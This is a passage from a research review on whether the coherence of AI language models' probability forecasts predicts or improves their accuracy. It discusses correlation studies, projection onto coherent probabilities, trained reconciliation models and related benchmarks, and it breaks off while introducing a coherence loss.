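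A model would produce this pattern if it pulled every answer towards 50%. Zhu and Griffiths explain the pull with a theory of human judgement in which a person imagines *N* samples of an event and blends the result with a starting assumption centred on 50%. An underlying probability θ then becomes, on average,

$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta+\frac{\beta}{N+2\beta},$$

where β is the strength of the starting assumption. With *N* = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B without A, and 0.7 for "A or B", which is coherent. The model will state 0.5, 0.26 and 0.66, and the first two now add up to 0.76.

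If the underlying probabilities are accurate, the pull makes the forecasts less coherent and less accurate, so models with a stronger pull will do worse on both. But if the underlying probabilities are overconfident, the pull can make the forecasts more accurate but less coherent. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, an underlying 0.9 becomes 0.82, which is closer to the truth. Zhu and Griffiths did not compare the answers with outcomes, so we can't tell from their results which case is more common.

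### Ten checks on the models of 2024

Paleka and colleagues used questions with known outcomes. They took 242 questions that settled between May and mid-August 2024 from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write 1,000 more from news articles about events in July and August. Both sets postdate the training data of every model in the study. GPT-4o then combined the questions into logically related groups, 500 for each of the ten checks. A language model scored how relevant the questions in each group were to each other, and the researchers kept the best 200 groups per check to avoid unrelated pairings, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest.

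Paleka and colleagues ran 15 forecasters, built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. Most models appeared twice, once answering immediately and once after writing out their reasoning. For each forecaster, they compared the average Brier loss on the original questions with two measures of incoherence on the groups, the logarithmic arbitrage measure and one they call "frequentist". The frequentist measure divides the size of a violation by the random error expected from a forecaster who estimated each probability by simulating the world many times. In the table, a positive correlation means that the more coherent forecasters were more accurate.

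| Check | Arbitrage, platform questions | Arbitrage, news questions | Frequentist, platform questions | Frequentist, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COND | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CONDCOND | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| AND | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| BUT | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| PARAPHRASE | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| CONSEQUENCE | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| EXPEVIDENCE | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
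| NEGATION | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| ANDOR | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| OR | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

COND, the product rule for conditional forecasts, has the highest correlation, at 0.92. The correlation for NEGATION changes sign on the news questions, where forecasters that handled negation better were slightly less accurate. This could easily be chance, because with 14 forecasters a correlation of −0.36 has a 95% interval from about −0.75 to 0.21. The 0.92 for COND also calls for some caution because it is the highest of 40 correlations, although COND's correlations were high in all four columns.

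Paleka and colleagues conclude that checks involving conditional probabilities are the best guides to accuracy, but EXPEVIDENCE also uses conditional probabilities and doesn't fit this pattern well. The pull towards 50% may better explain which checks track accuracy. Under this pull, forecasts of 0.7 for a statement and 0.3 for its negation become 0.66 and 0.34, which still sum to 1 and so pass NEGATION. Coherent forecasts also still pass PARAPHRASE, CONSEQUENCE, ANDOR, AND and OR, and the EXPEVIDENCE result changes little unless the two conditional probabilities are far apart. But coherent forecasts of 0.5 for P, 0.4 for Q given P and 0.2 for both P and Q become 0.5, 0.42 and 0.26, which fail COND because 0.5 × 0.42 is 0.21, not 0.26.

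BUT, COND and CONDCOND are the checks most sensitive to the pull, and a constant forecast of 50% fails only these three. On the news questions, their arbitrage correlations average 0.70, compared with 0.03 for the other seven checks. On the platform questions, the averages are 0.63 and 0.41. So coherence may have tracked accuracy in this study partly because some checks penalise forecasters that stay too close to 50%. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pull doesn't affect AND, which still had correlations of 0.54 to 0.72.

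Before calculating the correlations, Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters with a Brier loss above 0.25, such as the smallest Llama model answering without reasoning. They did this to avoid biasing the result in their favor, since a model that is bad at everything would strengthen the correlation. The same rule would also have excluded a perfectly coherent but very inaccurate forecaster, had there been one, and including it would have weakened the correlation.

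The correlation between Brier loss and a model's error rate on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Overall incoherence correlated only slightly more strongly with Brier loss by the arbitrage measure (0.62 and 0.49), and clearly more strongly by the frequentist measure (0.85 and 0.66). MMLU therefore predicted forecasting accuracy nearly as well as the arbitrage measure did, even though it includes no forecasting.

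### Fifteen models on stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar found a much closer relationship between coherence and accuracy in a narrower setting. They drew 100 stock-date pairs from August to December 2025 and gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns, with real dates but without the company's name. Each model then estimated the probabilities of the 14 events built from the four return bins.

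The 15 models' average Brier losses ranged only from 0.1966 to 0.2157, while their arbitrage profits differed by a factor of about 100. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.914. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit (the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero), but only 32 differed clearly in Brier loss.

The losses are close together partly because next-day returns are hard to predict. In the earlier example with true probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, perfect forecasts have an expected loss of 0.189 on the 14 events, compared with 0.214 for forecasts that give the four bins equal probabilities. The losses of the 15 models span a range about as wide as the gap between those two figures. The models' differences in accuracy may therefore reflect how well they judged the usual spread of returns more than any skill at predicting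 which stocks were about to move.

Andrews and Sarkar measured coherence and Brier loss on the same 14 events, so incoherence also raises the loss directly. Since projection lowers the total loss by at least the square of the arbitrage profit, incoherence added an average of at least 0.0028 per event to the loss of Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model. That is about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst losses among the 15 models, and the true contribution could be much larger. A high correlation between coherence and accuracy on the same questions is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that coherence would predict accuracy on other questions.

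Some models' training data may also have included the outcomes. GPT-OSS-120B came out before the test period, but Andrews and Sarkar note that several of the other models have training data that extends beyond that period. A model that had memorized the returns would be perfectly coherent and accurate, so memorization alone could create a correlation between coherence and accuracy. It probably didn't contribute much, since the models weren't given company names and even the lowest loss was far from zero. A model might still have memorized that the whole market moved sharply on a particular date.

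### Nine forecasting agents

FutureSearch tested agents that research each question on the web before answering. The questions in its benchmark are about events that have already happened, but the agents can search only a frozen copy of the internet from before the outcome. The full benchmark has 1,907 questions, according to Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page. FutureSearch compared nine agents on 1,430 yes-or-no questions that all of them had answered.

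FutureSearch measures consistency by having a language model review each agent's forecasts in date order, look for groups that don't make sense together, and revise them. The score is the average change to a forecast, in percentage points. The agent built on Claude Opus 5 needed the least revision (0.96 points per question) and was the most accurate, while the agent built on Claude Sonnet 5 needed the most (2.04 points) and was the least accurate. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85. The consistency score separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, and the Brier loss separated 22.

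Much of the correlation comes from Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which rank first and last on both measures. The overall correlation of 0.85 implies a correlation of about 0.68 among the other seven agents, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few agents. Opus 5's position is also somewhat uncertain because its training data reportedly run to May 2026, close to the dates of the questions. FutureSearch looked for signs that it had been exposed to the answers and found none.

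FutureSearch's reviewer also corrects forecasts that are coherent but implausible, so the score is not a measure of coherence in de Finetti's sense. If the reviewer forecasts reasonably well, it will tend to revise bad forecasts more, and the size of its revisions will predict accuracy even where the original forecasts were coherent. A reviewer that ignored the relations between questions and moved every forecast towards its own estimate could produce a similar correlation. A test would be to have the reviewer revise the forecast for each question without seeing the others, and check whether those revisions predict accuracy equally well.

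According to FutureSearch, most of the benchmark's questions have no related questions for the reviewer to compare, so the score also depends on a minority of the questions. FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells forecasts and its product documentation describes the same review as part of the service and cites the review's ability to predict accuracy.

### Does incoherence mark a model's own mistakes?

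Potash studied whether a particular incoherent answer is likely to be wrong, which a comparison between models can't show. The study looked at answers within each of seven recent models, using invented problems with known true probabilities. In one problem, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. Careful sources are right 85% of the time and careless ones 55%, and the model is given each source's past accuracy.

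Potash asked for four kinds of estimate in separate sessions. Their true values in this problem are:

- 0.307 that the plant will close;
- 0.258 that one of the sources, a newspaper, is careful, and 0.742 that it is careless;
- 0.114 that the plant will close if the newspaper is careful;
- 0.374 that the plant will close if the newspaper is careless.

The last three lines imply an answer to the first, because 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. A model is incoherent if its direct answer differs from the one its other estimates imply. Potash measures the gap in log-odds, where a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

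Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap exceeded 0.5 as when it was 0.1 or less. For the two most coherent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, this comparison is based on only two and four gaps above 0.5, respectively.

Part of the relationship is arithmetic, as Potash points out, because two different answers to the same question can't both be right. Difficulty probably explains some of the rest. The direct answers were off by an average of 0.09 log-odds when a problem stated every probability as a number, and by 0.69 when it used words such as "usually", partly because a model has to guess what number "usually" stands for. The gaps between answers were mostly larger on the verbal problems too. Mixing the two kinds of problem would therefore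 produce a correlation between incoherence and error even if incoherence didn't help identify which of several equally hard problems a model had got wrong.

A large gap is still a useful warning, because someone who can't judge how hard a question is can calculate the gap without knowing the answer. But it doesn't show which estimate to trust. When the gap was large, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but only 28% of the time for Claude Haiku 5.5.

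Across the seven models in Potash's results, average gap and average error have a rank correlation of about 0.85. Yet Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, and very different errors, 0.73 and 0.41. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate persistent incoherence from random variation between wordings. Error has a rank correlation of about 0.68 with the persistent incoherence and about 0.75 with the variation between wordings. With seven models the difference means little, but it raises the possibility that asking the same question several ways would rank models by accuracy about as well as measuring their incoherence does.

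Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, use "coherence" in a different sense, to mean agreement between a forecast and the forecaster's own arguments. They had small language models generate arguments for and against a statement about the future and score each argument. A formula turns the scores into an overall strength. For example, one supporting argument with a score of 0.6 and one opposing argument with a score of 0.4 give a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6. If the model gave the statement a probability of 40%, the method would discard the forecast, because the probability is below 50% while the strength is above 0.5.

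Gorur and colleagues applied this to 2,923 statements based on 595 questions from the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. With one argument on each side, GPT-4o-mini's forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 69% of all statements and for 80% of the 1,716 that remained after filtering, so only about 53% of the discarded forecasts were right. Llama 3's accuracy rose from 75% to 82%, but only 44% of its forecasts remained.

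These gains show that disagreement between a model's arguments and its forecast can identify doubtful answers, but 80% accuracy is easy to reach on this list. If no question had more than one correct answer, at least 80% of the statements were false, so somebody who rejected every statement would have done about as well as the filtered models. The filter also leaves the user with no forecast for the statements it removes. A forecast can agree with its arguments and still contradict the forecasts on related questions, so the experiment provides little evidence about coherence in the sense of probability theory.

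### General ability as a common cause

The simplest explanation for the correlations between coherence and accuracy across models is that models with more knowledge and stronger reasoning make more accurate forecasts and detect more of the logical links between questions. Coherence would then predict accuracy in the same way a general-knowledge test does. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result.

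To separate the two explanations, we need to know how strongly coherence depends on general ability. For example, if incoherence and MMLU error had a correlation of 0.8 among the forecasters in Paleka and colleagues' study, removing the part of each measure that MMLU predicts would reduce the correlation of 0.62 on the platform questions to about 0.36. With so few forecasters, the remaining correlation would be hard to distinguish from chance.

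General ability doesn't seem to fully explain why more coherent models are also more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent model in Andrews and Sarkar's test, although it dates from August 2025 and was tested alongside much newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The rank correlation between coherence and accuracy was 0.914 across 15 models, so the most coherent one must have ranked seventh or higher in accuracy. Its coherence was therefore a sign that it was reasonably accurate on this task, which its age would not have suggested. The amount of reasoning doesn't seem to explain the link either. The two most coherent models in Potash's study used the fewest reasoning tokens per answer, and when the same model reasoned longer about one wording of a question than another, its answers were no more coherent.

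If ability produces both coherence and accuracy, the more coherent of two unfamiliar models is still more likely to be the more accurate one. This inference fails when something changes a model's coherence without changing the information available to it. Putting all 14 stock questions into one prompt nearly eliminated GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, though it gave the model no new information about the stock. Comparing one model's answers to a joint prompt with another's answers to separate prompts would therefore be misleading. Even if every model receives identical prompts, the ranking might depend on the prompt, and Andrews and Sarkar say they have not ruled this out.

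### How much can a ranking by coherence show?

Each comparison covers few forecasters, so the correlations are imprecise. The table also includes a comparison from *JevBench* (2026), which tested 21 models that choose between fixed answers and give probabilities for them. Its coherence score also depends on other properties, such as whether a model's answers change when the same questions are asked in a different order.

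| Comparison | Forecasters | Correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues, platform questions, arbitrage | at most 14 | 0.62 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | 15 | 0.91 | 0.7 to 0.98 |
| FutureSearch | 9 | 0.85 | 0.3 to 0.98 |
| Potash, average gap | 7 | 0.85 | 0.1 to 0.98 |
| *JevBench* | 21 | 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.85 |

The intervals are standard approximations that treat the forecasters as independent. They are probably too narrow, because ten of Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models come from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Paleka and colleagues counted most of their models twice.

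The counts of separated pairs do not prove that coherence is the sharper test of accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar's 101 pairs are pairs of models with different arbitrage profits. The average length of the models' answers would probably also separate nearly every pair, without showing which model forecasts better. And where two models' Brier losses are too close to separate, nobody can check whether the more coherent model is also the more accurate one. For instance, FutureSearch reports that the Brier losses of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differ by only 0.0005 on about 1,900 questions, well within chance.

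*JevBench* suggests that coherence is a poor guide to which model is more accurate when the difference is small. Its three most accurate models, all right about 89% of the time, came tenth, seventh and fifteenth in coherence. Among the 14 models of the same general design as today's chatbots, accuracy varied only from 82.4% to 89.2%, while coherence scores ranged from 64.2 to 83.9. Of two smaller models that learned from the same larger one, the more coherent scored 69.6 for coherence against the other's 64.1, but answered 55.8% of the questions correctly against 82.3%.

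The correlations also come from forecasters that nobody had optimised to pass coherence checks, so they may not hold for forecasters that have been optimised this way. A developer can raise a coherence score directly by adjusting a model's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, but Paleka and colleagues found that this did not reliably make the forecasts more accurate.

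## Does making an AI system's forecasts coherent make them more accurate?

Making an AI system's forecasts coherent usually makes them slightly more accurate, but the method affects accuracy much more than the degree of coherence does. In two large experiments, projection lowered the average Brier loss by 5.5% and 2.8%. In the second, asking a language model to fix the inconsistencies itself also produced perfectly coherent forecasts but raised the loss by 4%.

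Experiments like these change a system's finished forecasts, then score the original and changed versions against the outcomes. They avoid a weakness of comparisons between models, where general ability might produce both coherence and accuracy.

### Projecting the forecasts of four models

Kotawala took 134 groups of related questions for each of four relations (negation, "and", "or" and paraphrase) from the collection that Paleka and colleagues built. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and Llama 3.3 70B each gave eight probabilities for every question. Averaging each model's eight probabilities for a question gave a mean Brier loss of 0.2197, and projecting each group of averages onto the coherent region lowered the loss to 0.2076.

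Projecting a single answer per question did almost as well, with a loss of 0.2085. Averaging eight answers would have helped much more if random variation between repeated answers had caused most of the error. The models mostly gave similar answers when a question was repeated, but their answers to different questions were incoherent with each other. Projection made a detectable difference only in the most incoherent quarter of the groups, which is expected because the guaranteed gain is the square of the distance the forecasts move.

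In a separate experiment, Kotawala measured the effect for each relation after assigning every question in a group to one of the four models at random, as if each model were a specialist component in a larger system. The experiment left out paraphrases and added 67 sets of rival outcomes from the prediction market Polymarket. The table gives the average Brier loss of the mixed forecasts at three stages.

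| Relation | No projection | Each model's forecasts projected before mixing | Mixture projected as well | Effect of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.2367 | 0.2301 | 0.2165 | −0.0137 |
| "And" | 0.2270 | 0.2186 | 0.2110 | −0.0076 |
| Partition | 0.2165 | 0.1864 | 0.1817 | −0.0048 |
| "Or" | 0.2538 | 0.2557 | 0.2584 | +0.0027 |

The partitions improved most overall, mainly because each model's own probabilities for the rival outcomes were far from summing to 1. The final rise for "or" is the borderline result discussed earlier, and it reflects the data more than the effect of projection.

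The other three effects have tiny p-values, below 10⁻⁴³ for negation, but they aren't independent evidence that coherence helps. When two forecasts must sum to 1, projection lowers their total loss by exactly the squared distance moved, whatever the outcome. The squared distance averaged 0.0286 over the negation pairs, so the average loss per question had to fall by half of that, or 0.0143. The measured fall was 0.0137, on the slightly smaller set of pairs with recorded outcomes. The experiment therefore shows how incoherent the forecasts were.

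Kotawala repeated the partition test with stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with its reasoning switched off. The average distance from the coherent region fell from 0.118 to 0.072, and projection still lowered the loss, by 0.012. The comparison gives a reduction of 0.018 for the original four models, but the table above gives 0.0048, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their relative size.

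### How much of the gain is calibration?

Kotawala also split the Brier loss into its parts, using the forecasts from all the models. The irreducible uncertainty was 0.2096 throughout.

| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0357 | 0.0173 | 0.2280 |
| Projected | 0.0229 | 0.0201 | 0.2124 |
| Recalibrated | 0.0004 | 0.0250 | 0.1850 |
| Recalibrated, then projected | 0.0005 | 0.0279 | 0.1822 |

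About four-fifths of the gain from projection came from better calibration. This makes sense for a model that generally overstates probabilities, because its probabilities add up to too much, and projection can remove some of the excess without using outcome data.

When some outcomes are known, recalibration can correct calibration far more thoroughly than projection can. Kotawala used Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model and relation to the outcomes of 30% of the data. This almost eliminated the calibration error. Projection then added an improvement of only 0.0028, all of it from better discrimination. Projection is therefore most useful when no similar questions have resolved yet.

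Projection improved the forecasts, but their loss of 0.2124 was still worse than the 0.2096 from always answering with the base rate.

Claude Haiku 4.5's training data may have included some answers to the questions from Paleka and colleagues, because those questions settled by August 2024 and the model dates from October 2025. Projection helped more on the Polymarket questions, lowering the average loss from 0.2201 to 0.1742. Those questions settled after Kotawala had fixed the model versions, so memorised answers can't account for the benefit.

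### A smaller gain on benchmark questions

The 2.8% figure comes from Yuan and colleagues, who used a stronger forecasting system and harder conditions for projection. They took their questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark based on prediction markets and regularly updated data such as economic statistics and share prices. They tested 243 market questions and 1,344 data questions, and weighted the two groups equally. GPT-5.1 answered each question after searching the web for material published before the question's release date.

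Claude Opus 4.7 then generated related questions for each original question: its negation, a set of rival outcomes, and a chain of narrower and broader versions. The average group had about seven questions, including the original. GPT-5.1 answered the generated questions separately, and projection made the forecasts in each group coherent. The Brier loss on the original questions fell from 0.1517 to 0.1474.

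That gain is smaller partly because the score covers only the originals, where the projection theorem offers no guarantee. The negations describe the same events as the originals, yet GPT-5.1's loss on them was 0.1765. Projecting a pair, meaning an original and its negation, replaces the forecast for the event with the average of that forecast and the one its negation implies. The average's loss is the mean of the two losses minus a quarter of the squared gap between the forecasts. The mean loss was 0.1641 and the average squared gap was 0.0468, so projecting the pairs alone would have given a loss of about 0.1524.

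That is slightly worse than leaving the original forecasts unchanged, although the total loss for a pair would have fallen from 0.328 to 0.305. Most of that reduction would have been in the loss on the negations. The 2.8% improvement must therefore have depended on the rival outcomes and the nested questions.

### Reconciling forecasts by reading the reasoning

Yuan and colleagues trained a fairly small open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to use the written reasoning that projection does not use. The model takes a whole group of questions, along with their forecasts and reasoning, and gives a new probability for each question.

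The training minimised a weighted sum of three losses:

$$L=0.33\,L_{\text{Brier}}+0.34\,L_{\text{change}}+0.33\,L_{\text{coherence}}.$$

- *L*_Brier is the Brier loss on the questions with known outcomes.
- *L*_change is the average squared difference between the new forecasts and GPT-5.1's original ones. It discourages changes that do nothing to reduce the other two losses.
- *L*_coherence penalises incoherence. For negations and partitions it is the squared amount by which the sum misses 1. For nested questions it is the average amount by which a narrower event's probability exceeds a broader one's, multiplied by five.

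Suppose GPT-5.1 assigns a probability of 0.6 to both an event and its negation, and only the event's outcome enters the Brier term. The table compares the training loss of four responses.

| New forecasts | Loss if the event happens | Loss if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both at 0.6 | 0.066 | 0.132 |
| Project to 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
| Keep 0.6 for the event, lower the negation to 0.4 | 0.060 | 0.126 |
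| Keep 0.6 for the negation, lower the event to 0.4 | 0.126 | 0.060 |

Projection is never the best of the four. Keeping whichever forecast was on the right side gives the lowest loss, so the training rewards the model for using the reasoning to work out which forecast to trust.

The training questions came out between March 2025 and February 2026, and the test questions came out after the release of both GPT-5.1 and the Qwen model. The table shows how the full method and the alternative methods changed GPT-5.1's forecasts. One column covers probabilities that should sum to 1, and another covers nested questions.

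| Method | Brier loss | Incoherent sums | Incoherent nesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, without the coherence penalty | −9.69% | −52% | −37% |
| Trained model, full method | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model, reading ten runs of the same question | −8.88% | −58% | −50% |
| Plain average of ten runs | −6.57% | −42% | −53% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, reading the reasoning | −5.83% | −18% | −2% |
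| Projection | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained model, without the reasoning | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |
| Pulling each forecast towards its group's average | −0.88% | −3% | −24% |
| Platt scaling with a fixed setting | +1.68% | +28% | +5% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts coherent | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |

These ten methods all started with the same system's forecasts, and those that removed more incoherence did not generally improve accuracy more. Across the methods, the rank correlation between the improvement in sums and the improvement in Brier loss is only about 0.08, far below the correlations found between different models.

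The full method was clearly more accurate than projection (p = 0.0014). But its advantage over averaging ten runs of the same question could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and so could its tiny differences from the version without a coherence penalty (p = 0.70) and the version that never saw a related question (p = 0.78). Yuan and colleagues say they need related questions, the penalty and the reasoning to improve accuracy and coherence together. That is fair for the two goals combined, but of these three components, only the reasoning made a clear difference to accuracy when removed (p = 0.0002).

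Without the reasoning, the trained model still received every question and forecast and still learned from outcomes. It improved the loss by about as much as projection did. This suggests that the forecast probabilities alone allow an improvement of only about 3% on these questions.

### Why perfect coherence made GPT-5.1 less accurate

In two rows of the table, GPT-5.1 revised its own forecasts, with opposite effects on the loss. In one, Yuan and colleagues listed the logical constraints and told the model to satisfy all of them. It did, but the loss rose by 3.98%. In the other, they gave it the reasoning behind each forecast but no list of constraints. Its forecasts stayed nearly as incoherent as before, but the loss fell by 5.83%.

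The model had no access to the earlier reasoning when it worked from the constraints. It was also told to reassess each probability rather than just make small adjustments. It probably replaced some forecasts based on web searches with guesses made without them. Because the two prompts differed in several ways, the comparison can't show how much of the loss in accuracy came from the missing reasoning.

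Platt scaling also gave opposite results in the two experiments, because they used different procedures under that name. Kotawala fitted the correction to known outcomes, and the loss fell by 15.9%. Yuan and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of every forecast by √3, a fixed setting from earlier work meant to counter a tendency to hedge towards 50%. GPT-5.1 evidently didn't hedge in the way the setting was meant to correct.

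The fixed correction raised the squared error in the sums for negations by 61% but lowered it for larger partitions by 5%. This difference makes sense if the original sums were mostly too high. If an event and its negation are both forecast at 0.6, the correction raises each forecast to 0.67 and their sum from 1.20 to 1.34. In a partition with several outcomes, most forecasts are below 0.5, so the same correction lowers them and can bring a sum above 1 closer to 1.

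### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built a system that repairs forecasts one question at a time. To answer a question, their ArbitrageForecaster:

1. generates related questions for a chosen check, such as the question's negation;
2. asks an ordinary forecaster for a probability for each;
3. finds the coherent probabilities that a bettor would use to secure the largest guaranteed profit against those answers;
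4. returns the new probability for the original question and discards the others.

For a negation, the third step averages the log-odds of the two estimates of the event's probability. If the forecaster gives 0.9 to an event and 0.3 to its negation, the second forecast implies 0.7 for the event, and the system returns about 0.82.

One ArbitrageForecaster can serve as the ordinary forecaster inside another, which repeats the procedure. Paleka and colleagues tried up to four levels with GPT-4o-mini, using negation, paraphrase, both together, and the "expected evidence" check. Each added level made the forecasts more coherent on the checks used. The improvement was largest for negation and smallest for expected evidence. But the researchers found no reliable improvement in accuracy or in coherence on the other checks.

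The projection theorem doesn't guarantee a better result from ArbitrageForecaster. One reason is that the theorem guarantees a lower total loss over each group of forecasts, but ArbitrageForecaster keeps only one forecast from each group. All of the improvement may be in the forecasts it discards.

The answers to different questions also come from different groups of forecasts, so they need not be coherent with each other. Paleka and colleagues give the example of three wordings of one question, with forecasts of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. When asked about the first wording, the system combines the first and second forecasts and returns about 0.55. When asked about the second, it combines the second and third and returns about 0.65. These answers still differ by 0.10, as they did before the repair.

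At the next level, the system combines 0.55 and 0.65, so the forecast for the first wording becomes about 0.60 and depends on all three wordings. With more levels, the forecasts for neighbouring wordings depend on more of the same original answers, so they move closer together even if all of those answers are wrong.

Finally, the betting step matches the logarithmic score, but the accuracy test used the Brier loss. In the example with 0.9 and 0.3, the coherent pair is 0.82 and 0.18. The total logarithmic loss falls by 0.07 whether or not the event happens. But if the event doesn't happen, the total Brier loss rises from 1.30 to 1.35, so the guarantee would fail here even if the test scored both questions.

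These preliminary experiments used one small model and only three of the ten checks. They show that a system can become more coherent without becoming more accurate, but they don't rule out gains from a wider set of related questions.

### Summing detailed forecasts

Another way to make forecasts coherent is to ask only about detailed outcomes and add up the answers. For example, a stock's chance of rising is its chance of a small rise plus its chance of a big rise. Using this sum in place of the model's direct answer about a rise removes any conflict between the broad and detailed forecasts.

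This repair is not guaranteed to improve accuracy, because it always replaces the broad forecast with the sum of the two detailed ones. Suppose the three forecasts have independent errors with a typical size of 0.1, so each has an expected squared error of 0.01. The sum of the detailed forecasts then has an expected squared error of 0.02, twice that of the broad forecast. Projection would instead give two-thirds of the weight to the broad forecast and one-third to the sum, which lowers the expected squared error to about 0.0067.

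Summing a model's probabilities for detailed outcomes can still give a better forecast than its direct answer if the direct answer has a larger error. For example, a model may use little reasoning to answer "Will the stock rise?" but more to estimate the probabilities of specific sizes of movement. In *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026), summing detailed answers raised one system's Brier loss and lowered another's.

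### Reviewing forecasts for plausibility

The revisions by FutureSearch's reviewing model lowered the Brier loss of its nine agents by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and the improvement was statistically significant for four of them. The gains may be small partly because most of the benchmark's questions have no related question.

It is also hard to credit them to coherence, since the reviewer may be improving individual forecasts with its own knowledge of the world.

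### Asking related questions together

In Andrews and Sarkar's experiment, putting all 14 stock questions into one prompt nearly removed GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence, as measured by arbitrage profit. That measure doesn't show whether the joint answers were also closer to the outcomes, and there is reason to doubt that they were.

Suppose a model's estimate for an event has a typical error of 0.1. If it answers questions about the event and its negation separately, with independent errors, projection reduces the expected squared error of each forecast from 0.01 to 0.005. If it sees both questions together, it can estimate the event once and subtract the result from 1. The answers are then coherent, but each still has an expected squared error of 0.01. Asking the questions separately would have revealed part of the error, and projection could have removed that part.

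Kotawala's results are more favourable to joint questioning. Asking models for their joint forecasts gave a Brier loss of 0.1534, compared with 0.2197 for the separate answers. This gain of 0.0663 is more than five times the gain from projection, which also makes the separate answers coherent, so coherence alone can't explain it. Seeing the related questions may have helped the models interpret each one or recall how events from 2024 turned out. But prompting for agreement can also make forecasts much less accurate. In the same comparison, a method labelled "prompted self-consistency" raised the loss to 0.3144, which is much worse than answering 50% every time.

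Giving separate components each other's forecasts doesn't make them fully coherent. In another of Kotawala's tests, each component forecast the probability of one outcome in a mutually exclusive set. Kotawala then gave the components the full list of outcomes, the other components' forecasts, and the rule that the probabilities must sum to 1. The average distance from the coherent region fell from 0.519 to 0.298, but the distance didn't reach zero in any of the 20 sets and increased in three. The events had not yet happened, so there was no Brier loss to compare.

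### Noise, evidence and new information

A repair can improve forecasts by cancelling noise, by pooling evidence, or by adding information that the original forecasts lacked.

The ten-run average in Yuan and colleagues' experiment gives an estimate of the noise. If a system's runs differ only by independent random variation, averaging ten of them removes nine-tenths of the resulting loss. The average lowered the loss by 0.0100, so the variation must have added about 0.0111. This means a single run typically differed from the long-run average by about 10 percentage points, which is large for a system answering the same question with the same instructions. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would have lowered the loss by about 7.3%.

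Averaging also removed 76% of the squared error in the sums for negations, but only 21% for larger partitions. GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its negation therefore conflicted mostly because of noise, while its totals across rival outcomes were too high or too low mostly because of a persistent error that more runs would not remove. Someone with ten runs could average them first and then project the averages, but Yuan and colleagues don't report that combination.

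Pooling evidence can improve forecasts more than cancelling noise can. Two forecasters who have read different sources may both have good reasons for their numbers, and the right forecast may be more confident than either of theirs. In the earlier two-session example, a forecaster who read both sources did better than projection. The trained model's 9.3% improvement exceeds the 7.3% available from averaging, possibly because it combined evidence from different pieces of reasoning. But the model did not clearly beat even the ten-run average, so the experiment is not enough to confirm this.

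The trained model also had information that GPT-5.1 lacked, because it had learned from the outcomes of earlier questions. Kotawala's Platt scaling was likewise fitted to outcomes, so neither gain shows how much coherence can improve accuracy without them.

New information can make forecasts less coherent. When Kotawala gave each component web search results for its own outcome, the average distance from the coherent region rose from 0.260 to 0.283. Each component had more evidence for its forecast but still had no access to the others' search results.

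## What happens to accuracy when a forecaster is trained for coherence alone?

Training a model only for coherence does not reward accuracy, and it can make the model less accurate. Projection is safe because it moves the forecasts no further than coherence requires, whereas training can move them further unless it includes a limit.

The closest thing to a direct test is in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, where Dragonevskiy (2026) trained a small language model to be coherent and to answer factual questions correctly. In two of the first four runs, the model ended up giving coherent answers that were either uninformative or confident regardless of the truth. None of the studies discussed here reports this in a model trained to forecast, so for forecasters it is only a prediction.

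### Why a coherence loss can't favour true forecasts

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each of which lowers a number called the loss. The slope of the loss, known as its gradient, sets the direction of each step. Suppose the loss for an event and its negation, with forecasts *x* and *y*, is the squared amount by which their sum misses 1:

$$C(x,y)=(x+y-1)^2.$$

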